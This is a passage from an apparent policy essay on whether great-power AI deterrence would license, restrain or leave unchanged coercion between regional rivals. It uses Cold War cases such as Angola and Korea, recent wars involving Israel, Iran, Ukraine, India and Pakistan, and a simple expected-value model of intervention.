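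Angola was a Portuguese colony due to become independent in November 1975, and three liberation movements were already fighting over it. South Africa invaded, with American encouragement, to stop one of them, the left-wing MPLA, from winning. Fidel Castro then sent Cuban troops, eventually 36,000, to save the MPLA. In *Cuba's intervention in Africa during the Cold War* (Oxford University Press, 2016), the historian Piero Gleijeses writes that Castro did not consult Moscow. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted better relations with Washington, opposed the operation, and refused for two months to help transport the troops. Gleijeses plainly admires Castro, but he cites the CIA, which later concluded that the operation had been "unilateral".

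Brezhnev tried to restrain Cuba, a Soviet client, for the sake of relations with the United States. Optimists about AI deterrence would hope for this kind of restraint from a great power, but he failed because Cuba had its own soldiers and its own reasons to fight.

Castro did consider the chance of intervention. Cuba had feared an American attack on the island for years. When the Iran–Contra scandal weakened Ronald Reagan, Castro decided it was safe to send his best aircraft and air defences to Angola, and Mikhail Gorbachev complained that he had not been asked. Under the licensing argument, regional leaders make this kind of calculation, and it led Castro to escalate. But the odds of intervention had changed because of an American political scandal, not a shift in the nuclear balance.

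### Superpower backing and civil war

de Soysa and Vadlamannati (2018), in *Superpower Surrogacy and the Onset and Duration of Civil War*, tested more generally whether superpower rivalry caused local wars. They recorded for each year of the Cold War which governments had the support of the CIA or of its Soviet counterpart, the KGB, and whether a new civil war began. The odds of a new civil war were about 90 percent higher where the CIA had installed the government, after they adjusted for income, population, oil, ethnic divisions and type of government. CIA support for a government that it had not installed did not raise the risk. KGB support had no clear effect in most of their tests.

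Their explanation involves money and weapons more than fear. If either side in a dispute can hope for a superpower's help, both have less reason to settle. A great power can therefore encourage a regional war by being willing to pay for it, whether or not it is afraid to confront its rival. Similarly, the United States or China could make regional attacks easier by giving partners better AI models, even without a deterrence regime.

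The study is weaker evidence on the paradox itself because it compares countries with and without superpower backing, not periods of stable and unstable nuclear balance. The number of governments with CIA support rose from 10 in 1947, when only the United States had the bomb, to 33 in 1973, when both superpowers had large arsenals. That rise fits the paradox, but the end of the European empires had also created dozens of new governments to support. The data also leave out aid to rebels, so Angola counts as Soviet-backed even though the CIA armed rebels there.

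Patrons could shorten wars as well as fuel them. Civil wars in which the CIA backed the government ended sooner than others, and the government won 28 of the 37 such wars that ended during the Cold War. De Soysa and Vadlamannati suggest that superpowers could often "pull the plug" because they were paying for the fighting.

### Ukraine and the wars of 2025

Park's *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling* (2026) comes much closer to the licensing claim. It proposes an "extended" stability–instability paradox, in which the nuclear balance between patrons leaves their clients room to fight. Neither Washington nor Moscow will risk a nuclear war with the other, so both keep a local war from spreading, and the clients can fight hard within that limit. Park applies this to the Israel–Iran war of June 2025 and to Ukraine. He also discusses India and Pakistan, where the ordinary paradox is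 enough to explain the fighting.

In Park's account, Israel could attack Iran because it expected Russia, Iran's partner, not to risk a clash with the United States. Russia may have reasoned this way, but it was also fighting in Ukraine and had never promised to defend Iran. Israel's own nuclear weapons complicate the case. Park attributes much of Israel's freedom to act to them, since they limited how Iran could respond and let Israel ignore American calls for restraint. The United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites itself, so the balance with Russia did not keep both patrons out.

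Ukraine fits the idea of a ceiling better. Fear of nuclear war has kept NATO from sending combat troops or closing the airspace, and its members have provided weapons and intelligence instead. But the attacker is a great power with its own arsenal, so the case is better evidence of what a great power can do under its own protection than of what a client can do under someone else's.

Bailo and Goldsmith dispute even this use of the paradox. In 2022 they thought Russia was acting cautiously even though its invasion was failing, which they considered inconsistent with an emboldened state. Ordinary conventional deterrence predicts that a weaker state will be cautious. They accept that the paradox would be relevant to whether Russia would have invaded if neither it nor the United States had nuclear weapons, but nobody can observe that.

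Park chose three wars as his cases, so he cannot say how often the same ceiling existed without a war, a fault that Bailo and Goldsmith also found in earlier work. He also treats mediation as part of the paradox, arguing that leaders accept a mediator out of nuclear anxiety. If both a war and its early end count as support, the theory becomes hard to refute. His article still makes the general form of the licensing argument plausible, and it implies that regional powers already have whatever freedom the nuclear balance gives them.

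### Licence, restraint or no effect

AI deterrence between great powers could affect regional rivals in two ways, or not at all. Under the licence effect, great powers hold back from regional quarrels and their clients attack more. Under the restraint effect, great powers rein in their clients because they don't want to be dragged into a confrontation. If there is no effect, what happens depends on local disputes and weapons, as it largely did at the start of the Vietnam War.

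The first two effects both occurred in Korea within about a year, when Stalin restrained Kim in 1949 and then approved his invasion in 1950. The superpowers' interest in avoiding war with each other had not changed, but Stalin's estimate of American resolve had. So we cannot predict which effect to expect just from knowing that great powers fear a confrontation, because that fear can lead a government either to stay out of a regional fight or to work to prevent it.

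Mehta (2023), in *The Patron's Dilemma*, argues that the same things that make a nuclear guarantee work also tempt the protected state to take risks, a problem economists call moral hazard. The patron can reduce the temptation only by making its commitment less certain, but the protected state's enemies will notice the uncertainty too. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay show with a formal model that moral hazard can improve security, because an aggressor may leave a country alone if an ally's resources make that country more willing to fight back.

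In AI deterrence, restraining one side of a dispute can license coercion by the other. If Washington told a partner not to retaliate against a neighbour's hacking because doing so might draw in Beijing, the neighbour would have less to fear. To avoid this, the great powers would have to cooperate to restrain both rivals at once.

Firm great-power intervention may also change the form of conflict. Cunningham (2016) argues in *Preventing Civil War* that potential rebels who expect an outside power to intervene overwhelmingly for the government see no chance of winning and don't start a war. He finds fewer civil wars in countries with such protection. But their governments, feeling safe, are more repressive, and their opponents turn to other kinds of dissent. If great powers reliably punished open attacks, regional rivals might similarly turn to theft and harassment that are hard to trace.

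### An example: gains of 5, losses of 20

An example with invented numbers shows when each effect would matter. Suppose that two countries dispute an island, and one of them can use AI-enabled hacking to disrupt the other's ports. If no great power intervenes, the attack gains the attacker 5. If one does, with sanctions or a cyber attack of its own, the attacker ends up 20 worse off. With a chance of intervention p, the attack is worth

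5(1 − p) − 20p = 5 − 25p.

It pays only if p is below 20 percent.

Suppose p is 25 percent before AI deterrence. The attack is worth −1.25, so the attacker holds back. If the victim's patron now fears that intervening could lead it and the attacker's patron to sabotage each other, p might fall to 10 percent. The attack is then worth 2.5, so the attacker goes ahead. This is the licence effect. If instead both great powers worry that hacking between their clients could spread to their own datacentres, they might agree to punish it. If that raised p to 40 percent, the attack would be worth −5.

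In this example, AI deterrence changes whether a government attacks only if it moves p across 20 percent. A government that sees a 10 percent chance of intervention is already attacking, and one that sees a 60 percent chance will still not attack if the chance drops to 45 percent. Only governments near the threshold would respond. A lower p could also encourage larger attacks, which the example leaves out.

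The chance of intervention, p, also depends on whether the patron identifies the attacker and then decides to act. If each has a probability of 50 percent, p is 25 percent. AI deterrence would affect the decision to act, while AI tools would affect identification. If AI helped hackers hide and cut the chance of identification to 30 percent, p would fall to 15 percent and the attack would become worthwhile, even if great powers were as willing to act as before. A rise in regional hacking could therefore come from better tools alone. An attacker that openly demanded the island would lose this advantage by identifying itself.

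### Two pairs of rivals

The two countries in the example have no nuclear weapons. If they did, as India and Pakistan do, the attacker would also have to consider the risk of nuclear war with its neighbour. Suppose such a war would reduce the attacker's payoff by 1,000, and the attack has either a 0.2 or a 0.6 percent chance of starting one. The expected value of the attack then falls by 2 or 6.

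| Chance of outside intervention | Neither has nuclear weapons | Both have them, 0.2% risk of nuclear war | Both have them, 0.6% risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.75 | 1.75 | −2.25 |
| 15% | 1.25 | −0.75 | −4.75 |
| 25% | −1.25 | −3.25 | −7.25 |

With a 0.2 percent nuclear risk, the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of intervention is below 12 percent, and with a 0.6 percent risk it is never worthwhile, whatever the great powers do. Local nuclear weapons can therefore make the great powers' attitude less important, or irrelevant.

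The prospect of outside involvement could also encourage an attack. Pakistan's Kargil planners hoped for mediation in 1999. Suppose a raid gains 5 if mediators stop the fighting early and loses 5 if they don't. The raid is then worthwhile only if the chance of mediation is above 50 percent. If the great powers were preoccupied with each other and paid less attention to South Asia, this raid would be less attractive. As in Kapur's account of nuclear danger, the same change can encourage one kind of attacker and discourage another.

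Less mediation would not make South Asia safer overall. Without American pressure to stop, a raid that did happen might last longer. But if Washington and Beijing feared a confrontation over AI, they would have a new reason to calm the region, so mediation could just as well come faster.

Great-power AI deterrence seems most likely to have little or no effect on coercion between India and Pakistan, because politics and technology probably did more than great-power deterrence to cause India's strikes since 2016. This judgement rests on a few crises, and it could change if China offered Pakistan much better AI.

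The licence effect would be easier to find between two countries without nuclear weapons, one dependent on American AI and the other on Chinese AI. The two Koreas were in a similar position in 1949, when both governments wanted to attack and needed a patron. A patron that ran the models on its own computers could cut off a client within hours, faster than the United States could have withdrawn its advisers from Seoul. A client that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would be more like Castro, who sent his troops first and argued with Moscow afterwards. This suggests, though only by inference, that restraint would be weaker, and licence more likely, where clients own the tools than where patrons control them.

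### What to look for

To test whether AI deterrence makes regional coercion more likely, researchers need a date on which that deterrence began. If MAIM already exists, as Hendrycks and colleagues claim, there is no clear earlier period to study. A public understanding between Washington and Beijing, or an act of sabotage that both acknowledged, would provide a usable starting point. Researchers could then compare the same rivals before and after that date, as Bailo and Goldsmith did for nuclear weapons.

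They would also need pairs of rivals for comparison, because cheaper AI tools will reach many countries at the same time.

| Effect | Regional attacks | Conduct of the great powers | Reasons in leaders' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Rise most between clients of rival AI powers, but avoid chip factories and datacentres | They respond less often, or more mildly, than to similar attacks in the past | Planners mention the great powers' fear of a clash over AI, as Stalin mentioned the American mood |
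| Restraint | Fall between those clients, or become harder to trace | They cut off models, chips or intelligence to a client that attacks | Planners drop an operation after a patron's warning, as Kim had to in 1949 |
| No effect | Follow local events such as elections, militant attacks and arms deliveries | They respond as they did before | Planners discuss their neighbour and hardly mention AI rivalry |

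If AI-enabled attacks rose at the same rate between rival states with and without great-power patrons, the cause would probably be better tools. If they rose only among clients of rival AI powers, that would suggest that deterrence between the patrons was licensing regional coercion. Researchers would still have to rule out that the patrons had supplied their clients with more capable AI, or that American guarantees had weakened for other reasons.

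Secrecy will make counts of attacks unreliable. If great powers collude in hiding attacks, as they hid their air combat over Korea, a year with few recorded attacks may only mean that attacks went unreported. The reasons will take even longer to emerge, since historians did not get the Soviet records on Korea until the 1990s. An earlier sign could come in the next crisis between India and Pakistan, if American officials were slower to call the two capitals than in 2019 and 2025 and attributed the delay to their dealings with Beijing over AI.
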